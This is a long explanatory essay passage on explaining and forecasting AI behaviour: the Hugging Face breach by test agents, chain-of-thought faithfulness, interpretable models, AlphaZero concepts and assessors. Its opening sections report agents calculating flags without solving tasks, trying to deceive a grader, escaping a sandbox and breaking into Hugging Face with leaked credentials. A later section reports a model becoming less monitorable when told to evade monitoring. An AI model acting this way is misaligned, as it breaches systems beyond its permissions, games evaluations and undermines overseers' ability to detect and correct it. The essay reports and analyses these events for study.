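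On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found that it could leave text in the shared store by creating folders and naming them. It posted a request for help. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were posting, and by 13 July about 1,200 had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

The agents soon worked out how to calculate the correct flags without solving the tasks. They had also concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that a grader would read the record of their work and reject flags obtained this way. Hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to deceive this grader. Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI was not using such a grader, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the calculated flags.

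The agents targeted Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, because they linked it in their written reasoning with information about the test. One agent found login details that users had accidentally exposed on the internet. On 11 July, other agents used these details, together with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to gain deeper access. The share of agents on the message board taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%, and about 700 took part in total. Many agents stopped running at the same moment on 12 July, probably for some external reason, so the attack was already fading when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

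### What the agents were looking for

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked. Fortune (2026) had instead reported in July that they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for solutions to the test, and OpenAI had given a similar explanation in August.

They based this partly on 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An AI model classified the reasons each agent gave in its written reasoning, which could include several.

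| Reason for joining the attack | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared computing resources or login details | 66 |
| General exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the same model had to pick one main reason for each agent, it picked the grader for about 60 agents and solutions or earlier records for about 30, so the two explanations differ mainly in emphasis. Wijk and colleagues did not check these classifications closely. The model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it misled them.

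The difference still affects the choice of defence. Hiding the answers would have been reasonable if the agents had been searching only for answers, but many of them already had the correct flag.

The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside the task. One agent wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". A few held back, including one that refused to join and one that vetoed a plan to email a real researcher. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that tried to alert a person.

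### Training, warnings and interaction

OpenAI traced the behaviour partly to training. In one training task, an agent had to make a post on a practice website show a particular time, but the website had no way to set the time. The agent searched its surroundings, took control of the computer and changed the time from there. The reward it received made similar behaviour more likely. The rate of such probing rose during one of the training runs that produced the research model.

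The test's scoring may have contributed to this. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian news article based on a report in Fortune, describes an analysis by the computer scientist Brad Knox and two co-authors. An agent that could not solve its task received the same failing mark whether it admitted failure or was caught cheating. Suppose that mark is 0 and undetected cheating scores 1, the same as success. If cheating escapes notice with probability q, it scores q on average, so any chance of escaping notice makes cheating score better than admitting failure. This evidence is second-hand, and Knox considers the scoring only one probable cause.

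Several warnings came before the attack, according to OpenAI's report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent in training, whose task needed web pages that it could not reach, tried and failed to get internet access through the shared store |
| 12–13 May | Agents began leaving notes for one another in the store |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet; around this time an internal team noticed the notes and some of the forbidden access |
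| 27 June | A security alarm led staff to agents in ExploitGym that were using the store as a message board; the staff on call advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity made the store unavailable, and staff discovered that someone had gained administrator access |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the tests after rebuilding the store and blocking the known flaws |

OpenAI says that its incident-response leaders did not grasp the importance of the message board at the time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

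The agent that tried to escape on 8 May did so before the message board existed, so contact with other agents did not create the tendency. Interaction did greatly increase the tendency's effects. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, because the results would help the others. Within hours, one successful break-in changed what hundreds of agents were doing.

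Vagueness explains little of this behavior, because the instructions prohibited it. The goal was exact but unreachable, which made it more dangerous than a vague one might have been. The environment was meant to be closed, but ordinary security faults opened it, including login details that many agents shared and a store that could access the internet for them. Better isolation would probably have prevented the attack without any change to the models.

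After the incident, OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and software it uses in its products. In these experiments, which it describes as preliminary, it found that the tendency to break into infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. However, it expanded that monitoring after studying the attack, which makes the claim weaker evidence of how well the monitoring works.

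OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first understood the attack mainly as a security problem and later as a case of models resorting to unintended strategies on hard tasks. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its safeguards. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, another agent escaped its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. It also alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the training run continued for two more hours. No court has tested these allegations, but if the account of the September escape is correct, fixing the flaws from July did not remove the tendency to look for others.

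### Limits of case reports

Nobody published a detailed investigation of the ChatGPT updates that users hardly noticed, or of the days when Waymo's remote staff answered every request promptly. Even failures may go unreported. According to IBTimes UK, California's complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 times it lost control of its agents during testing, but had made only 27 of them public.

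A count of failures is also hard to interpret without a count of uneventful runs. Eighty losses of control in 8,000 test runs would be a rate of 1%, while 80 in 80 million would be one in a million. The Hugging Face investigation is unusual in including a rough total. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in these tests. If there were 20,000, about 6% used the main message board and 3.5% joined the attack. Over 90% of the agents active on the board at the height of the attack joined it, so reading only about the board would give a very different impression of how these models usually behave.

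Causes look clearer once the outcome is known. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Bonta calling the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture at OpenAI" and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, saying in August that it felt "very weird and unprecedented". One of the three outside investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack had surprised her.

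The value of the 27 June alarm as a warning depends on how many similar alarms led to nothing, even if it seems an obvious reason to stop the test now that we know what happened in July. Ignoring such an alarm is reckless if one in two comes before a serious breach. If only one in 5,000 does, stopping every test would be very disruptive, though it might still be right when the possible harm is large. The same applies to the testers who felt that GPT-4o was slightly off, since testers presumably have doubts about many updates that turn out well.

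Companies write many of the first accounts of their own systems' unexpected behavior, and they have reasons to prefer some explanations to others. Zillow blamed unpredictable home prices, which reflects less badly on its managers than a decision to buy too fast. A company that sells AI agents may prefer to blame missing tools rather than the model. Outside investigators help, but they depend on the access companies give them. Wijk and colleagues could not run the research model, and their work did not cover OpenAI's training, safeguards or response.

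According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations of this kind to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. Rerunning the test with one change, such as making every task solvable or removing the shared store, could settle some of these questions. The Zillow case cannot be rerun in this way, because the company's 2021 house purchases cannot be repeated at a slower pace.

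## Tests of whether behaviour can be explained afterwards

Rerunning a case with one thing changed is also the most direct way to check an explanation. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a mistake by Gemma 3 27B, a language model from Google. The model received a script with a function that returns random whole numbers. Given the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but the model usually gave the range as 2 to 9. The script called the inputs "max" and "min", so the model may have relied on the names instead of doing the arithmetic. It made the mistake in 26 of 30 answers with those names, and in 1 of 30 with the inputs renamed "a" and "b" and the calculation unchanged.

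This experiment tests faithfulness, which is how well an explanation identifies the factors that actually produced the behaviour. Researchers also test simulatability, which is how well someone can use the explanation to predict what the system will do in a new case. The explanation about names also does well on this test, because it correctly predicts that "upper" and "lower" would cause the same mistake.

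A correct prediction alone doesn't show that an explanation helped, because people can often guess a model's answer without one. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) therefore sets out a procedure in which the predictor guesses twice. The predictor first sees a question, the model's answer and a changed version of the question, and guesses how the model will answer the changed version. The predictor then sees the explanation and guesses again. The explanation's benefit is the increase in accuracy, so a rise from 70% to 80% counts as 10 percentage points.

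An explanation of a model's behaviour can be good even if the behaviour is bad. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes a hypothetical model that refuses a request if and only if it contains the word "bomb". The rule is poor, but anyone who knows it can predict that the model will refuse a request for a bath bomb recipe.

### Readable models for tables of data

Many systems in banks, hospitals and courts predict one clearly defined outcome from a table of facts. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argued that developers of such systems should use models simple enough to read instead of building opaque ones and explaining them afterwards. Rudin called it a myth that readable models are necessarily less accurate.

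Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial program with more than 130 inputs that American courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. According to Rudin, a three-rule model that uses only a person's age and number of past crimes predicts new arrests equally well. Fewer inputs also leave less room for data entry errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing at least one error.

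Rudin objects to explaining an opaque model afterwards because the usual method builds a second, simpler model to imitate the first, and the imitation may give the same answers for different reasons. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model that included race to COMPAS's scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal record in the data, so a model that uses race can copy the scores fairly well even if COMPAS ignores it. In that case, the simple model would predict most ordinary cases correctly but would wrongly predict different scores for two people of different races with the same age and record.

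She also found that readable models can improve accuracy when the data are messy. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the records included free-text repair notes and accounts of cables from the 1890s. The performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on the same version of the data. Readable models helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions, and correcting these improved performance significantly.

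Later comparisons support a more limited version of the argument. *XNNTab* (2025) reports scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for readable and opaque classifiers on seven datasets. On five of them, the better of two standard readable methods scored within about 0.04 of the best opaque one. On the other two, it scored 0.10 and 0.19 lower. Choosing the wrong readable method can lower the score much more. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.36, while a decision tree scored 0.93 and the best opaque model 0.97.

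*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) gives a reason for such gaps. A generalised additive model, one of the main readable types, makes a prediction y by adding up a separate contribution from each factor:

y = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

Additive models sum a separate contribution from each factor, so anyone can read off what each one contributes. But they cannot represent the danger of two medicines that are harmless alone and dangerous together, because each medicine's separate contribution to the risk is zero. These models remain competitive on tabular data, especially small datasets, but lose accuracy where many factors interact.

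Research is mixed on how much accuracy is lost by using readable models. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025), a review, describes a comparison on 16 biological and pharmaceutical tasks in which readable models were slightly less accurate. Another study in the review, of real policy decisions, found no direct trade-off, but it also found that readable models were not inherently easier to explain. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. They could tell fairly reliably from a dataset's features which method would do best when the task was to predict a quantity, but not when it was to sort cases into two classes. The comparison included no opaque models, so it cannot show how much accuracy is lost by using readable ones.

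Besides a clear target, the readable models have the advantage of inputs that someone has already reduced to a table with meaningful columns, such as age and past crimes. A photograph or a chess position doesn't come with such columns.

### AlphaZero's chess concepts

Chess has an exact goal and a closed environment, yet the strongest chess programs are hard to explain. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without training on human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, nevertheless found many human chess concepts inside its network. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, then looked for concepts that human players did not have.

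They represented a concept as a list of numbers, v, that picks out a pattern in the network's internal activity. AlphaZero examines many possible continuations before it moves. Schut and colleagues searched for a v with as few important entries as possible such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ is the internal activity along the continuation AlphaZero preferred and z⁻ is the activity along an inferior one. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality. They kept a concept only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped a further 27.1% because human games could account for those concepts about as well as AlphaZero's games.

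Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles, without any verbal description of the concepts, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so this was a test of simulatability.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
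|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 25% | 47% |

The players improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, did equally well on 3 and got worse on 2. The study had four participants and no comparison group, and Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. The puzzles may have varied in difficulty, and the examples may just have encouraged the players to look for stranger moves. The score may also understate what they learned. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that players in the final round often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another.

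In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero would first have moved the bishop further forward to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance exposed the enemy king, which made a queen sacrifice worthwhile a few moves later. A strong player can follow this once someone points it out, but Schut and colleagues warn that their verbal descriptions may not fully capture the concepts.

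AlphaZero has an exact goal, to win, but knowing that goal does not explain any of this. KataGo's exact goal likewise did not prevent its odd defeats. The low scores at the start are not typical of chess as a whole, because the researchers looked for concepts in positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero chose different moves.

### Written reasoning in language models

Unlike AlphaZero, reasoning language models write a step-by-step account of their work, called a chain of thought, before they answer. To test whether this account is faithful, researchers ask a multiple-choice question and then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably changed its answer, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

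Chen and colleagues ran this test in 2025. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young repeated the test with 498 questions on 12 models whose trained parameters are publicly available. These models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. The rate varied greatly with the type of hint but little with the size of the model.

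| What the hint claimed | Cases in which the answer changed | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option before | 650 | 35.5% |
| An expert favours this option | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question give this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

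Chance may explain part of the low figure in the top row. Models sometimes change their answer when a question is repeated, regardless of the hint. If they had switched to the hinted option by chance in 3% of the nearly 6,000 runs with the hint in that row, about 180 of the 650 changes would have had nothing to do with the hint. In those cases, reasoning that didn't mention the hint would have been accurate.

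The overall rates also depend heavily on the method. For DeepSeek-R1, Chen and colleagues found 39%, Chua and Evans (2025, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*) found 59%, and Young found 74.8%. Young used more explicit hints and more lenient judging than Chen and colleagues, and the model may have changed between the studies. On the same 10,276 cases, Young's first way of judging gave 69.7% and the second gave 82.6%. Comparisons within one study are safer. Chua and Evans found that a DeepSeek model without reasoning training described the influence of a hint only 7% of the time, compared with 59% for DeepSeek-R1, so this training seems to help.

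Users often see only the final answer, which is a much worse guide to what influenced the model than its chain of thought. Young counted keywords and found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%.

Tests with planted hints are narrow because the experimenter already knows what to look for. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also reports unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and defends it with a different argument each time. Good results in hint tests may not carry over to ordinary questions. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method that gained 35 percentage points in hint tests but only 2 on general benchmark questions.

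An explanation that is not fully faithful can still help people predict a model's behaviour. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked people and language models to predict how older models, including GPT-4, would answer altered yes-or-no questions. Reading the older model's explanation raised a weaker language model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. The stronger model gained less because it already guessed fairly well without the explanation, so the value of an explanation, like the unpredictability of a system, depends on who is predicting. People also predicted better with explanations. Justifications written after the answer helped at least as much as step-by-step reasoning.

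Researchers can also try to read a model's internal activity instead of its text. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation with another model and asked whether a certain edit to the prompt would change that model's behaviour. They then let it use one of three tools that translate internal activity into words or labelled features. None of the tools improved its predictions, although all three had helped uncover deliberately planted behaviour in earlier tests. The tools' outputs nearly always mentioned both the edited feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected the two. In cases where the feature did cause the behaviour, one tool's output said so only 0.6% of the time.

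Editing the prompt and rerunning the model worked much better. For instance, this showed that one model had turned a comedy into a story of psychological decline because the request contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". With "I love being accepted", the story stayed a comedy. Each such investigation costs $1 to $2, but it requires access to the model and a repeatable situation.

Written reasoning can also become less informative from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, reports that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that an observer is less able to detect unwanted behaviour by examining its output, including its reasoning. Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. The model's system card, as quoted by The Stack, calls the change "a substantial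 decrease".

OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. The results therefore do not show that Astra's reasoning is misleading in ordinary use. But they do make written reasoning weaker evidence for investigators, who relied on it to work out why agents attacked Hugging Face. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies developing its architecture to the point where people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all.

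Astra and Sol do broadly the same kinds of work, so the decline is better evidence that a model's design and training affect how well people can explain its behaviour than that vague goals or complex environments do.

### Finding the cause of a failure in a group

When several agents fail at a shared task, an investigator has to find out which of them went wrong, and when. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected records of failed tasks from 127 groups of language-model agents in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. An algorithm had assembled all of the groups except Magentic-One, a carefully designed group of five agents.

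Three experts read the records and named the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step. A step is decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps to match, would have turned failure into success. If there were several such steps, the earliest counted. The work took 84 hours in total, and the experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their initial judgements. They settled doubtful cases by discussion, so the answer key reflects their informed opinion, not the results of rerunning each task.

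Zhang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to do the same job in three ways. The figures below are averages over both kinds of group, with and without the correct answer to the original task.

| Method | Named the right agent | Named the decisive step |
|---|---|---|
| Read the whole record at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Repeatedly choose the half that contains the mistake | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Read one step at a time and stop at the first mistake | 32.1% | 14.2% |
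| Choose at random | 21% | 12% |

The best method for finding the step did barely better than chance, and reading the whole record did worse than chance. Two early reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, did not consistently do better than GPT-4o. These models are all old now, and current ones may do much better.

The methods did better on some less demanding questions. For Magentic-One, the whole-record method came within five steps of the decisive step 43.1% of the time. All three methods also correctly identified which of its agents caused the most failures overall. Diagnoses that are individually unreliable can therefore still help a developer decide which agent to improve.

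Failures were harder to explain when the records were longer. On Magentic-One's longest records, of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found the decisive step almost 0% of the time. Part of this fall in accuracy is unavoidable, because a longer record has more steps to choose from. But the methods also became worse at naming the responsible agent, even though the group had the same five agents throughout.

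### Goals and surroundings in these tests

None of these studies varied how fully a system's goal was stated, or how complicated its environment was, while measuring the quality of explanations. Zhang and colleagues came closest when they compared diagnoses made with and without the correct answer. Knowing the answer usually helped, and in one comparison it raised accuracy at finding the decisive step from 15.3% to 25.5%. But the agents had the same goal in both cases, so the comparison varied only what the investigator knew about success.

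The claim that vaguer goals and more complex surroundings make behaviour harder to explain therefore rests on comparisons between different systems and methods. A three-rule model that predicts new arrests is easier to explain than a group of agents searching the web, but the two differ in almost every respect, and researchers tested their explanations in different ways. AlphaZero fits the pattern poorly, because its goal is as exact as any discussed here, yet world champions still needed lessons to anticipate its moves.

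Vague goals may make explanation harder. Karvonen and colleagues excluded from their main tests unstable behaviour, such as changing a story's hero from Sarah to Anna after a trivial rewording of the request. They doubted that anyone could predict such changes from any property of the model that people can currently put into words. A request for a story leaves the hero's name open, so there may be no better explanation for "Anna" than an accident of wording. To test the effect of vague goals directly, researchers could use programming tasks that exist in both complete and vague versions, collect a model's explanations for its programs, and measure whether those explanations help people predict its behaviour equally well for both versions.

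## Tests of whether behaviour can be forecast beforehand

Someone forecasting a system's behaviour has less to work with than someone investigating it afterwards, because the system has not run yet. A system's average score is little help in forecasting a single case. DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, scored 79.8% on problems from an American mathematics contest, but using that figure as a forecast would assign the easiest and hardest problems the same chance of success. Researchers have therefore tested whether people, or programs trained to make such forecasts, can tell in advance which cases a system is more likely to get right.

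### Forecasts by people

People often judge what a language model can do by how hard a question seems. In *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested GPT and LLaMA models that are now several generations old. The models did better on questions that people found easy, so difficulty helped predict their performance. But even the larger models with more training on human feedback made mistakes on easy questions, so no level of difficulty guaranteed correct answers. According to the researcher Andreas Kaltenbrunner, quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, these models tended to give plausible wrong answers instead of avoiding the question.

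In later notes, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues give dozens of examples of similar problems in o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two other models from 2024. The examples, which they call anecdotal, don't show how common the problems were.

People also generalise from one answer to the next. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked survey participants how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how a model had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate. They collected 18,972 examples from 79 kinds of task. Most random pairs of questions changed nobody's estimate, so the researchers used a program to find pairs that would. The program also predicted that people would change their estimates more often after a wrong answer (46% of the time) than after a right one (32%).

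These habits can make a better model less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. A user of the first model soon learns to ask only for arithmetic and always gets the right answer. A user of the second may assume that it can do all three. If that user asks the same number of questions of each kind, a third of the answers will be wrong.

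Vafa and colleagues then estimated how well eight real models matched people's expectations. GPT-4 did best when right and wrong answers counted equally, but worst for a cautious user who relies on a model only when at least 99% sure it will answer correctly. The researchers conclude that larger models can create false confidence. The evidence for this is thin, because the eight scores for the cautious user ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392. People's estimated confidence on questions that the model got wrong therefore differed by only a percentage point or two between models.

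In *Predictable artificial intelligence*, Zhou and colleagues describe experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux in which people distrusted a system after one mistake on a question that seemed easy, and trusted it too much after one success on a question that seemed hard. Their forecasts had an average Brier loss of about 0.25, compared with 0.15 for a well-calibrated predictor. Forecasting 50% every time would also give 0.25. Participants also tended to give the system every task or none, although giving it only some would have worked better.

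### How to train an assessor

Researchers call a program that forecasts another system's success an assessor. They build one as follows.

1. Run the system on many cases and record whether each outcome was valid.
2. Describe each case by facts available before the run, such as the length of a question or the fog on a road.
3. Set some of the cases aside, and use the rest to fit a statistical model that turns the facts into a probability of success.
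4. Compare the model's forecasts for the cases set aside with the recorded results.
5. For a new case, enter the facts and read off the probability, without running the system.

A few well-chosen facts can be enough. Zhou and colleagues report results for agents that entered a competition of simulated navigation tasks.

| What the forecaster used | Brier loss |
|---|---|
| The most common result | 0.453 |
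| The average success rate of all agents | 0.248 |
| Each agent's own success rate | 0.176 |
| The agent, and the size, distance and position of the reward | 0.154 |
| The agent and every recorded feature of the task | 0.148 |

One agent in the competition succeeded more often than another but was much harder to predict. A user who can choose which tasks to hand over might reasonably prefer the more predictable agent.

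A system's own confidence can also forecast whether it will succeed. In a test on reformatting messy data, the largest GPT-3 model's confidence predicted its success more accurately than an external assessor did, with a Brier loss of 0.096 compared with 0.125. But the model had to run before anyone could read its confidence, whereas the assessor needed only the request. Rabanser and colleagues found that on GAIA's open-ended tasks, newer systems' confidence is not always a better guide to their success.

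### Forecasts from the demands of a task

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces ADeLe, a method that describes very different questions on the same 18 scales. Shared scales are useful because features of one kind of task, such as the size and distance of a reward, don't help forecast the answer to a legal question. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven measure how much a question demands of abilities such as logical reasoning, and five measure the knowledge it requires. The other two measure how unusual the question is and how much work it involves. The amount of work matters because ten easy sums need no more mathematical skill than one, but leave more room for error. ADeLe also measures, separately from the 18 scales, how hard the answer is to guess.

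GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on these scales. On a sample, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the consensus of five people.

A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. If a model has an ability of 2 in logical reasoning and a question demands 4, the model will probably fail, and a likely reason is that its logical reasoning is too weak for the question.

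Zhou and colleagues trained an assessor for each of 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek, none newer than early 2025. They compared each assessor with two others that used the text of the question instead of the scales. The table shows the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for guesswork and 1 for a perfect forecaster.

| Questions to forecast | Demand scales | Language model trained on the text | Averaged word data |
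|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Unfamiliar tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Unfamiliar benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The scales had no advantage in accuracy on familiar tasks, but the assessor that used them took four seconds to train, compared with 300 hours for the language model. They helped most on unfamiliar benchmarks, where the assessor based on word data did slightly worse than guesswork. The probabilities from the scales differed from the actual success rates by an average of about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on unfamiliar benchmarks.

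Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the version published in *Nature*, gives an accuracy of about 88% for forecasts of whether models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B will succeed. In the 2025 version, GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, so always forecasting success would have been 71% accurate for that model.

Reasoning models were harder to forecast on new material. For OpenAI's o1, the measure in the table fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on unfamiliar benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues think the collection had too few questions hard enough to challenge the best models. It also had few tasks that required a system to act in a changing environment or deal with people, so the study doesn't show how well the scales would work for an agent in an office.

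### Refusing the least promising cases

An assessor makes it possible to reject requests on which a system would probably fail. In the test on reformatting data, the GPT-3 models were right 55.2% of the time. Rejecting every request with a forecast chance of success below 1% avoided 46% of the failures and lost 1.5% of the correct answers. For 1,000 requests, that means avoiding about 206 of 448 failures and losing about 8 of 552 correct answers.

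| Rule | Right | Wrong | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer all 1,000 | 552 | 448 | 55.2% |
| Refuse 214 and answer 786 | 544 | 242 | 69.2% |

The models reached the higher success rate by answering only 79% of the requests. The assessor had given each refused request less than a 1% chance of success, but about 4% of them (8 of 214) would have succeeded, so its lowest forecasts were too low. A stricter rule could raise the success rate further, but it would also refuse more requests that the models could have answered.

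In *Predictable artificial intelligence*, Zhou and colleagues define a safe operating region, which they call a validity envelope. It is the largest set of cases that meets both of these conditions:

average forecast of validity ≥ ω and average forecasting loss ≤ σ.

The operator chooses the limits ω and σ. The limit on loss is needed because a forecaster who predicted success in every case would always meet the other condition.

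Suppose a driverless car completes 99% of its trips safely in clear weather, 90% in mist and 40% in dense fog. Of 1,000 trips, 500 are in clear weather, 300 in mist and 200 in dense fog, and the assessor knows the probability of a safe trip in each kind of weather.

| Weather in which the car drives | Share of trips | Success rate | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear only | 50% | 99% | 0.01 |
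| Clear and mist | 80% | 95.6% | 0.04 |
| All three | 100% | 84.5% | 0.08 |

With ω = 0.95 and σ = 0.05, the car may drive in clear weather and mist but must refuse trips in dense fog. If the operator raises ω to 0.98, the car may drive only in clear weather and must refuse half of all trips. Both limits apply to averages over the whole region, so good results in clear weather offset those in mist, where one trip in ten fails. An operator who wants every passenger to be safe should apply the limits to each kind of weather separately.

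### Operating domains

A driverless car's operating domain is the stated set of conditions under which it is meant to drive, such as certain roads, speeds and kinds of weather. Setting these limits helps only if someone can recognise the conditions in time. Zhou and colleagues warn that giving control to a human driver in difficult conditions can make things worse if the driver cannot reliably predict when those conditions will occur.

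An operating domain that describes single trips can also miss failures that involve a whole fleet, such as the backlog of requests to Waymo's remote staff during the San Francisco power cut. An assessor trained on separate trips would have had no information from which to forecast that backlog.

### Trials on realistic requests

Before releasing a new language model, a developer can replay requests that people sent to an older one and check the new answers. Real requests include vague wording and unusual combinations of tasks that test writers may not think of. But someone still has to decide which faults to look for. OpenAI was not testing for flattery when it released the GPT-4o update. Replaying old conversations would probably have produced flattering answers, but a grader that checked only whether they were correct and helpful might have passed them.

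Rare faults are also easy to miss. If a fault occurs in 1 in 10,000 conversations, a sample of 10,000 has only a 63% chance of including it, and a 95% chance requires about 30,000. A service with ten million conversations a day would produce the same fault about 1,000 times a day.

A replayed conversation also contains the user's replies to the old model, and the user might have replied differently to the new model. Replay is even harder for agents, because their actions change the files and websites they use next.

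The instructions and software around a model also affect its behaviour. When OpenAI reran ExploitGym with its product setup, its agents were much less prone to break into infrastructure. A forecast based only on that setup would therefore have badly underestimated the danger of the original test.

### Vague goals, new conditions and reactions

All these methods need a record of which outcomes were valid. For a request to plan a pleasant weekend, validity depends on who is judging. Zhou and colleagues note that this can add uncertainty, because people may rate the same outcome differently. Suppose a system gives everyone the same hiking plan and 60% of people like it. A forecaster who knows nothing about the users has a Brier loss of at least 0.24. If the forecaster knows who likes hiking, the loss may be much lower. A vague goal can make success harder to forecast even when the system's behaviour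 doesn't vary, and information about the user may help more than information about the system.

An assessor can also become outdated, because it is trained on the results of one version of a system and an update may change which cases that system gets wrong. The results on unfamiliar benchmarks show how much accuracy ADeLe lost when the questions changed, but that test used the same models.

Refusals can change what people ask. Suppose people had reworded the 214 refused requests, and half of the new versions had got past the assessor but still had a 4% chance of success. The success rate would have fallen from 69% to about 61%, wiping out more than half of the gain from refusing. An adversary could do more damage by searching for requests that the assessor wrongly rates as likely to succeed, much as KataGo's opponents searched for positions that its training had not covered. The developer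 could retrain the assessor on the new requests, but people might then change their requests again. Whether this process settles would depend on how strongly they react, as in the theory of performative prediction.
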